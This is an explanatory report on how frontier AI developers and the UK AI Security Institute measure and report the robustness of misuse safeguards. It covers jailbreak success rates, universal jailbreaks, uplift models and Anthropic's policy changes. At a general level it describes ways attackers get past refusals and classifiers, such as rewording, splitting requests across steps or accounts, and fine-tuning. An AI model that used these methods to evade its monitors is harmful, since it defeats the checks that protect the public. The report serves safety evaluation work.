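# Reporting standards for safeguard robustness in frontier AI safety frameworks

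## What safeguards are and how their strength is measured

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced ("frontier") models for, and commits to certain steps if a model has them. These capabilities could lead to large-scale harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, helping with serious cyberattacks and, in many frameworks, automating AI research. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation non-profit METR, counted twelve frameworks as of December 2025. All twelve provide for safeguards, meaning measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model able to give it. Nine also set conditions under which the developer would hold back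 a release.

Under most frameworks, the developer tests a model and, if it reaches a capability threshold, can release it only with safeguards. For example, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered (usually called "uplift") towards making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys it, so the release decision depends on what counts as sufficient. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes the same two stages as typical of its members in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). They first assess the capability, then assess the safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

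Capability results don't measure how strong a model's safeguards are. Testers run capability evaluations with the safeguards off or turned down because they want to know the most that a model could do for someone who got past all of them. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates these "maximal capability evaluations" from "safeguard evaluations", which testers run once the safeguards are on and repeat whenever the model is trained further, given a new tool or built into a larger system. Two models with identical scores on a virology test can have very different safeguards.

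### The layers

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025 under its High threshold for biology and chemistry, the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025) lists safeguards including refusal training, classifiers that monitor traffic in real time, and enforcement against accounts.

Refusal training acts on the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of declined requests, or rewards it for answers preferred by human raters or by another AI working from written principles. The model learns to refuse direct requests but keeps the underlying knowledge. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, a model that refuses a direct request may still answer when someone rewords it, breaks it into steps or puts it in a different context, and a few dozen harmful training examples can undo the refusals of a model that outsiders can fine-tune. Developers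 can patch each weakness they find, but the model then starts refusing harmless requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

A classifier is a separate AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it scores as harmful. Some developers prompt an ordinary language model to do this job. Others train a model for it, which takes longer to build but can check an answer while the main model is still writing and cut it off midway. A linear probe is a kind of classifier that needs less compute and reads the main model's internal activations instead of its text. The main reason to use a classifier is that it may still block a request whose wording gets past the main model's refusals. But a classifier can only score the input it receives. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that an attacker can exploit this by splitting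 a project into steps that each look harmless, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

Access and account controls determine who can use the model. A developer can check identities, block sanctioned countries, release first to a small group, or close the accounts of people who misbehave. These controls keep out casual and anonymous users, but people can get around them with stolen identities or software that hides their location, and they don't stop a vetted user with bad intentions. They also allow a developer to offer one model in several deployment configurations, each with its own users and safeguards. For example, verified medical researchers might get a version that discusses pathogens more freely than the public one does. A measurement of safeguards therefore applies to a particular configuration, and a single figure for the model omits the differences between configurations.

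In after-the-fact monitoring, developers search logs for patterns that no single message reveals, and human reviewers assess the unclear cases. This can catch a user who gathers material over weeks without triggering a filter. The developer can't retract an answer the user already has, but can close the account, alert the authorities if the case is serious enough, and learn what the classifiers missed. The logs raise privacy problems, and human review is slow.

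All of this depends on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. Developers have tried to rid the model itself of dangerous knowledge, by filtering it out of the training data or by making a finished model "unlearn" it. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that modest effort can reverse unlearning, and that filtering tends to remove useful biology along with the dangerous kind.

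Layering safeguards can reduce the share of attacks that succeed. If refusal training lets through 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%, the two together let through 0.5%, provided they fail independently. But if the attacks that get past refusal training are also the ones the classifier misses, the combined rate could be as high as 5%. The Frontier Model Forum describes the goal as imperfect layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". Only testing them together can show whether a given system's layers fail independently.

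### The basic measures

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, and it needs a companion:

Refusal rate = harmful requests that the model declines ÷ harmful requests tested

False-positive rate = harmless requests that the safeguards block ÷ harmless requests tested

A system that blocks everything scores 100% on both measures, so a refusal rate is not very informative without the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that are blocked. Even a 1% false-positive rate means that a service receiving a million harmless biology questions a day blocks ten thousand of them. A developer can nearly always catch more harmful requests by lowering a classifier's threshold, but this also blocks more harmless ones.

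Attack success rate describes what happens when somebody is trying. It depends on a number of tries, k, and on a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful:

Attack success rate = requests with at least one harmful answer within k tries ÷ requests attacked

The name is slightly misleading because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out, the rate counts the goals an attacker reached and not the number of attacks it took. A goal reached once in a hundred tries counts the same as one reached every time. Studies also use different denominators. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen incoming prompts, divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations, and sensibly reports the monitors' detection rate and false positives beside the result. A percentage is almost uninterpretable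 without its k, its judge and its denominator, and comparing two such percentages requires even stricter conditions.

A high refusal rate does not show that a model's safeguards are robust, because refusal tests mostly use plain requests, and an attacker who gets a refusal will ask some other way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models the same 50 harmful requests, first plainly and then through eight published jailbreaks (ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards). Another model judged the answers by scoring how specific and convincing each one was. When asked plainly, with one try per request, Qwen3-8B gave no answers that the judge counted as harmful. Under one of the jailbreaks, it gave 25. This result can't be used as an estimate for any commercial system, because the models were small and had no classifiers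 around them, nobody validated the judge for this setting, and the team didn't repeat the whole experiment. It does show that a model can score perfectly on plain requests and very poorly under attack.

Even a tester who does attack may understate the exposure by reporting one attack at a time. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose a measure they call union coverage:

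Union coverage = requests that at least one variant of the attack breaks ÷ requests tested

Suppose three attack variants each succeed on a different 20 of 100 requests. The best single attack success rate is 20%, but union coverage is 60%, because an attacker who tries all three variants succeeds on 60 of the requests.

A universal jailbreak, by contrast, is a single jailbreak that works on many different harmful requests in a domain. In the same notation, it is one variant whose own success rate across the domain exceeds a required share. Testers set that share differently, so "we found no universal jailbreak" can mean different things. Universal jailbreaks matter because building a weapon takes answers to a long series of questions, and one such jailbreak lets the attacker search only once. If union coverage is high but no universal jailbreak exists, the attacker must search again at nearly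 every step and risks detection each time. Some testers therefore now measure how many hours or how much money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

### Repeated attempts

The number of tries deserves a worked example, since it can change a result more than the safeguard does. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

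P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) in a hundred. A developer who reports failure on 1% of attempts and a tester who reports breaking 63% of requests could therefore be describing the same safeguard. Cutting p tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the attacker's chance over a hundred tries to 9.5%, but an attacker who makes a thousand tries still has a 63% chance.

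Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar rise without a jailbreak. They gave the 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, at an ordinary sampling temperature. When they sampled one answer per request, the judge flagged none as harmful. When they sampled 100 answers per request, it flagged at least one for half of the requests, though an informal manual review put the share nearer 42%. A cruder judge, which only checked whether an answer lacked stock refusal phrases, put the share at 100%, but some of the answers it counted as harmful were gibberish.

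The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for harmful answers, and its errors are independent, then after a hundred attempts at any given request there is a 63% chance that it will have recorded a perfectly robust system as broken.

Real attempts are not independent, and the departures from independence can bias estimates in either direction. Requests differ in difficulty, for example. An average p of 1% might mean that one request in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do, in which case a hundred tries at each still break only 1% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 chat models. As they increased the randomness of the models' outputs, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 tries climbed. Success became less likely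 on many prompts, but prompts that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success, which was enough to raise the rate over 49 tries.

An adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does, so p can rise from one try to the next. A test that uses a static attack, such as a fixed list of prompts, will miss this. If a developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, k is ten, and the attacker's chance of success in the example above stops rising at 9.6% until they open another account. One way to think of the layers is that refusal training and classifiers lower p while account controls lower k, so a test on accounts that nobody can close measures only p.

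### Results before and after safeguards

In early 2025, the complaint about developers' reports was more basic. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed the leading companies' disclosures in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) and found that most gave results only with safeguards or only without them. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only on the model with its safeguards. Anthropic reported capability tests on a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how often it still refused. Meta gave one sentence on chemical and biological risk for Llama 3.1. OpenAI did best, giving figures for both versions of o1 in its system card, the report a developer publishes alongside a model.

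Their proposal is to report both. The "pre-mitigation" model is one that refuses nothing, and developers may have to build it specially, because ordinary training mixes helpfulness and refusal together. Testing it estimates the harm if the safeguards fail. The "post-mitigation" model is the one that customers get. Crossing the two results gives four cases:

| Capability before safeguards | Behaviour after safeguards | Conclusion of Bowen and colleagues |
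|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses consistently | Minimal risk; probably safe even as a downloadable model |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | Possibly safe to release now, but the developer needs better safeguards before a more capable successor |
| Dangerous | Refuses consistently | Possibly safe behind a restricted interface; no access to the weights, and strong protection against theft |
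| Dangerous | Often complies | No release of any kind until the safeguards improve |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* illustrates its table with four models, all of which have long since been replaced by newer ones, so the results are only of historical interest. Lacking access to versions without safeguards, the team estimated capability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that touch on dangerous knowledge but rarely trigger a refusal. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of them and the other three models with 10–15%, or about four to six requests each. With the danger threshold at 60% accuracy and the compliance threshold at 20%, GPT-4o landed in the bottom row of the table, o1 in the row above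 it, and the other two in the top row. The paper acknowledges that both thresholds are arbitrary. The choice affects the results considerably, since none of the four models would count as dangerous if the danger threshold were 80%.

In a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), a company may show either that the model lacks the dangerous capability or that it reliably refuses. A developer could therefore object to testing both. Bowen and colleagues answer that both results help with planning, since today's refusal training will have to protect more capable future models. That reply is fair for weak models, though not decisive. The objection mostly fails for a model above the threshold, because the company can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability and must rely entirely on the safeguards. A second, practical objection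 is that a version that refuses nothing is itself worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues would address this risk with tight security and restricted access. They would also let companies publish only whether a model crossed a threshold and share the full results in confidence with government institutes.

The scheme's weakness is the "after" result. In the case study, that result came from plain requests, so o1's consistent refusals don't show how it would respond to people trying to get around them. The paper also recommends a separate robustness evaluation that covers jailbreaks and fine-tuning access. For a model in the third row of the table, release depends on that evaluation.

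## The UK AI Security Institute's method for judging safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, founded in 2023, that tests frontier models before and after their release. In February 2025 it published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, a five-step procedure with a short template that turns the steps into questions for developers. It hoped that developers would test their safeguards more rigorously and present the results in similar ways. Three months later, institute staff and outside researchers published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which describes an imaginary company that follows the five steps and then argues in writing that its AI assistant is safe enough to deploy.

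### The five steps

The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. Most companies already have usage policies that set rules for users. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute's summary of the procedure, recommends turning a rule that users may not carry out malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. The developer should also specify the attackers it is considering and its assumptions. In the institute's example, the attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts as serious once it has taken more than two weeks. This detail makes it possible to test whether the safeguards meet the requirement, whereas a general promise of "robust safeguards" is too vague to test. A pass applies only to the attacker specified, since safeguards that stop this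 novice may not stop a funded group with trained biologists.

Step two is a plan that lists the safeguards in three groups. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as attackers learn. The imaginary company has refusal training, classifiers on inputs and outputs, identity checks, and account bans, with a report to the police in the worst cases. For maintenance, it pays a bounty to anyone who reports a jailbreak, buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice could afford, and retrains its models every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it has found. The institute excludes protection against model theft from the plan and accepts that developers won't show commercially sensitive details to everyone.

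In the third step, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence can come from red-teaming (of the whole system or of one layer), fixed sets of harmful requests, or automated attacks by other AI systems. The institute wants third parties to collect the evidence, or at least to assess what the developer collected. A developer's own staff have a reason to be lenient when they test a product the company wants to sell.

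The fourth step is a plan for testing again after release, because people will find new jailbreaks. Bounty programmes are one way to do this testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have said the programmes launched by OpenAI and Anthropic could help, much as rewards for reported bugs make ordinary software more secure.

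Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are enough, and writes down why. The institute sees value in having outsiders critique this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. But the five steps don't set a threshold for what counts as enough. The institute acknowledged this gap in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, where it asked which measures of safeguards to use and what thresholds to set on them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* still finds "no agreed way" to judge whether safeguards are effective. The example safety case is an attempt to supply a threshold by converting red-teaming results into an estimate of harm.

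### From red-teaming to an estimate of effort

The imaginary company asks specialists in the threat to write a set of harmful requests that covers the main routes to the harm. Testers then try to get the model to answer them. They can reword a request, split it up, combine parts of several answers, and take the requests in any order, including easiest first. A grader scores each submission from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The company combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond the hours tested.

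These curves show how much time each further success takes. This is closer to what an attacker would want to know than an attack success rate, which measures how many of a fixed number of tries succeed.

Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to test this way. Testers would spend much of their paid time opening new accounts if the company banned them as readily as it bans customers. So the company leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

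With daily retraining, a tester who has a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues assume that a real novice could use at most three answers a day and would lose the jailbreak at the next retraining. During the test, the company therefore retrains after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. They call this choice conservative, but it is conservative only if the novice doesn't stockpile answers. Someone who finds a jailbreak in the morning could ask fifty questions before the evening and read the answers over the following months. The assumption is more plausible if later questions depend on what goes wrong in the laboratory, because the attacker can't ask those in advance.

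The estimate also depends on the testers being at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. The company hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, drops the weakest contractors, and excludes anyone who owns its shares. It gives them at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have, provides a cash budget, and lets them search the internet for existing jailbreaks. If a company fell short on any of these measures, its testers would take longer and its safeguards would look stronger.

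### From effort to risk

Suppose the testers needed four hours per request. Whether that would put off an attacker depends on how long attackers are willing to keep going and how much the assistant helps them. Clymer and colleagues combine these in what they call an uplift model:

Uplift = a × D × (average chance of success with the safeguarded assistant − average chance of success with no assistant)

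Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The averages run over attackers who give up at different times. Specialists estimate a, D, how long attackers persist, and how the chance of success grows with time when there is no assistant. They use capability evaluations to estimate the same growth for an assistant without safeguards. Red-teaming supplies the remaining piece, E(r), the total time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. If an attacker with an unprotected assistant would make Q requests per week, then

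chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) weeks = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q weeks

In other words, the attacker makes the same progress as before but takes longer over it.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Testers spend an average of three hours getting each request past the safeguards, and trigger one ban for every ten requests. Replacing a banned account takes ten hours, which adds an hour per request and brings the total to four. A novice who would make ten requests a week with an unprotected assistant would therefore need 40 extra hours, or a second working week, to make the same ten requests. After 24 weeks, this attacker would have got as far as he would in 12 weeks without safeguards.

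| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Success with safeguarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 70% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 2% | 30% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 0.4% | 5.7% | 1.4% |

If there are ten attempts a year and each success causes £100 million of damage, the expected damage is £4 million a year with no assistant, £57 million with an unprotected assistant and £14 million with a safeguarded one. The uplift is therefore £53 million a year without safeguards and £10 million with them. If the company has set its threshold at £20 million, it can release the assistant only with its safeguards.

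The red team has no influence over several of the numbers that decide whether the assistant passes. Each attempt adds £1 million of uplift on average, so the assistant passes with ten attempts a year and fails with more than twenty, and nobody has good data on how many people try. The result also depends on how long attackers persist. If 25% of attackers, rather than 10%, kept going for 24 weeks, and correspondingly fewer gave up after four, the uplift would be £22 million and the assistant would fail with the same safeguards and test results.

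Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model and say that some are false, but that all of them "can be made conservative". Several do look easy to fix with cautious inputs. For instance, the model assumes that a novice needs a fixed number of requests per day, and the company can set that number at the top of the plausible range. Other assumptions are harder to fix. In the model, the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and the number of attempts is the same whether or not the assistant exists. An assistant that made success more likely might also lead more people to try, or lead them to keep trying for longer. A company could raise its estimates to allow for this, but it would have little evidence for deciding by how much.

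### What happens at the threshold

The company commits to three policies. It won't deploy an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold. After release, it keeps the red team working, for months if necessary, and updates the estimate as the team finds new attacks. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the company has one month to lower it by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

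The paper describes the one-month limit as arbitrary but offers a way to check whether a given limit is short enough. The researchers simulated a deployment in which novices start attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. The risk rose gradually because attackers still had weeks or months of work to do. With the example's parameters, it took three months to cross the threshold, so a company that reacts within one month would have some time to spare. In the invented example above, the uplift would likewise climb gradually from £10 million towards £53 million, passing £20 million on the way.

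The three-month figure depends on the chosen parameters and on the assumption that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, though one that makes the news could well do so. The argument also fails if someone with a universal jailbreak could do large-scale damage within days and the company needs a month to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. Threats with many routes to harm are difficult too, since no set of requests is likely to cover them all.

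The safety case arranges all this as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't increase risk above the threshold. Three claims support it: that the assistant could raise risk that far only through the one route to harm under study, that the tests and policies keep that route below the threshold, and that the company will keep the safeguards in place. Each divides into smaller claims with evidence attached. This layout lets critics point to the exact claim they reject, and it shows how much of the argument rests on judgement. For three of the smaller claims, none of which red-teaming tests, the evidence is "expert assessment". These claims are that the requests represent what attackers would ask, that the uplift model's assumptions are conservative, and that its parameters are conservative.

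Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and urge caution wherever a conclusion is sensitive to its details, though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also doubt that adding conservative assumptions would solve the problem, because a company that keeps "crying wolf" with its estimates would take on a heavy burden for little benefit. They seem right about this trade-off, but it leaves regulators and the public in an odd position.

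The company that wants to release the model also picks the experts and the inputs, and a modest change to either can reverse the decision.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

In its own published results, the AI Security Institute uses a simpler measure, the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) counts any jailbreak that reliably extracts forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By the time of the report, the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

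The time needed to break a model's safeguards varied widely. The report compares two leading models released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. On the earlier model, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack then worked 98% of the time. The later model took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which worked 89% of the time. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". That ratio is correct, but it comes from only two models and one successful attack on each. It shows what the better-defended models had achieved, but doesn't establish how fast safeguards in general were improving.

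The same report contains evidence that progress was uneven. A universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 30 minutes to find in one recent model and at least ten times as long in another provider's. On a single model, the experts needed five hours to jailbreak biological requests and ten minutes for requests of another kind. A model with downloadable weights took 20 minutes to jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. Across models in a public red-teaming competition, capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

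*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives second-hand accounts of two results from 2026. It reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. It also cites Anthropic's model card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline in June after a US export-control order. According to CNAS, the card reports that the institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it within days to agentic use, in which the model works through many steps. The commentary gives neither a success rate nor the testers' hours for Fable 5, so these results can't be compared with the seven hours of 2025. The drop from seven hours to six might mean that safeguards had not improved, that the testers had improved, or that they had tested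 a different kind of request. CNAS also reports that new automated attack methods have made jailbreaks easier to find, which would shorten the times even if safeguards stayed the same.

The time needed to jailbreak a system depends on the testers as well as the system. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than the seven hours its expert took, but it gives no figure. If a novice needed fifty times as long, the search would take 350 hours, or nearly nine working weeks, and many would give up. But novices don't have to find a jailbreak themselves if somebody else publishes one. Suppose a search takes 100 hours on average and is equally likely to succeed in any hour. If 100 people search independently at the same time, the first will succeed after an average of one hour. A small team of testers can't reproduce a search by that many people, however skilled its members are, which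 is a good reason to keep testing after release.

The measure also omits what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. In the invented example, a single seven-hour search would delay an attacker by less than one day in 24 weeks, and the safeguards would achieve almost nothing. If the developer instead patched every jailbreak within a day, and each new one took another seven hours to find, an attacker who made two requests per working day would need five jailbreaks for the ten requests in a week of progress. That would add 35 hours, nearly as much as the 40 extra hours per week of progress that reduced the uplift to £10 million. Seven hours can therefore mean very weak or fairly strong protection, depending on how quickly the developer notices and responds.

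The institute warns that a jailbroken model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it. A developer can also increase the time it takes to find a jailbreak by blocking more harmless requests, so that time should be reported with a false-positive rate.

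## Anthropic: from a fixed safeguard standard to Risk Reports

In May 2025, the same month that Clymer and colleagues described an imaginary company's safety case, Anthropic published the same kind of argument for a real model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic was releasing the model and could no longer rule out that it would help a novice make a weapon. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the model's safeguards met the standard Anthropic had set for this situation.

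The standard came from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework. Its early versions grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A rewrite in February 2026 withdrew that commitment and introduced regular Risk Reports.

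### The level 3 standard

Level 3 applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it reasoned that the danger came mainly from large numbers of such people reaching a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft of the model to give them access.

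The standard is therefore meant to stop only jailbreaks that give their users something close to the unguarded model across the whole domain. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, discusses the evidence on these jailbreaks under the heading of "highly effective universal jailbreaks".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required safeguards robust to persistent attempts at misuse. For a system open to the public, the company had to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. The company also had to be able to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. For internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, access controls combined with monitoring could replace the red-teaming requirement.

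None of these requirements contains a number. In October 2024 Anthropic had replaced its list of specific safeguards with a description of the outcome they should achieve, so that it could change the safeguards as it learned. This left its own executives to decide what "highly unlikely" and "consistently" meant. Only the consequence of failing the standard was fixed, because Anthropic had promised not to deploy a model that failed it.

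Anthropic had announced the design of the safeguards in advance, in a plan that is still on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The plan combined access controls (with vetting for partners who needed looser safeguards), real-time classifiers, and monitoring after the fact, in which a model that needs little compute would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. When a new jailbreak appeared, the company would retrain its classifiers or, if it had no patch ready, adjust the model's instructions.

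The real-time classifiers already had a public test record. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming on a prototype, during which nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. A later version raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but it was tested mainly with automated attacks. The red-teaming result and the low refusal figure therefore describe different systems. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak within a week.

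Anthropic judged for itself whether all this was enough. The public version of its report leaves out proprietary information, details that could help attackers, and analyses the company was still refining.

### The classifiers of January 2026

Anthropic's next published test gives a better idea of what its safeguards can do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a low-compute first stage screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. That classifier reads the answer in the context of the conversation, so it can catch an answer that looks harmless by itself. Over about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

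Testers found one serious vulnerability in 1,700 hours of work, which is more informative than the count of 198,000 attempts. The attempts averaged about 116 an hour, or one every 31 seconds, so an "attempt" was probably closer to a single message than to a worked-out attack. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a failure rate of 0.0005%, but an attacker who spends a day refining one idea may send hundreds of messages that fail before one succeeds. The number of hours needed to find a vulnerability also depends on how skilled the testers were.

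The bar for a universal jailbreak was also high. An attack that fully answered seven of the eight questions would not have met it, though those answers might greatly help someone who could find the rest of a weapons protocol elsewhere. Some testers would have counted that attack as universal, because they require success on only more than three quarters of the requests.

The classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in 2,000. This is a small burden on the average customer, but most customers don't ask about biology. If 1% of requests concerned biology and all of the refusals fell on them, the classifiers would be refusing 5% of biology requests, and a working virologist might see a much higher share. The figure for all traffic shows that the system is commercially viable, but not how many legitimate researchers it obstructs.

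### What version 3 changed

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy a month later and revised it four times in the next five months. Version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes affecting evidence about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Described required safeguards by outcome; introduced reports on whether they suffice |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separated company plans from industry recommendations; introduced Risk Reports |
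| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction; narrowed the guaranteed readership of unredacted reports |

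The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board.

The policy now lists safeguards for each dangerous capability in two columns. One contains Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

For weapons that already exist, Anthropic's plans for itself are close to its recommendations for developers in general. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its models. This would probably require "a strong case" that jailbreaks can't get past the safeguards reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this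 recommendation continuously but doesn't guarantee it. It also promises to keep its level 3 protections or better ones, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers".

That promise is more concrete than most in the policy, but it would be hard to enforce because the policy doesn't specify a test for comparing the robustness of two classifiers. If Anthropic repeated the attacks of 2025, almost any newer classifier would pass, because its developers would have trained it on those attacks. Testing with the attacks of 2026 would require running the old classifier against them too. And a safeguard that is as robust as its predecessor still protects less well as attackers improve and the model behind it becomes more capable.

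Anthropic's own plan differs from the industry recommendation for novel weapons. Until May 2026, this threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that could replace the rare specialist such a team would otherwise need, for weapons whose damage would be comparable to COVID-19's or worse. The new threshold therefore requires a more capable model but includes less destructive weapons. The industry recommendation at this threshold is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as level 3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It says it expects to meet the recommendation for existing weapons, but doesn't say so for novel ones. Level 3 protections were designed to stop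 novices, and applying them to more topics doesn't make them harder for experts to break.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and some internal ones. The report must describe the safeguards for each model, discuss how effective they are, estimate the risk that remains, and explain why the benefits justify it. This is broader than the old safeguards report, which covered whether one set of safeguards met one standard. Risk Reports don't accompany each release, but when Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks.

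Anthropic's staff write the report, collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders, and then send the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the trust must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to a danger that other developers create anyway.

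### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that no single developer can control the total risk. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, argues that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that in practice, Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better.

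Some conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic can't. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that in many cases it won't have enough information to know whether either condition holds.

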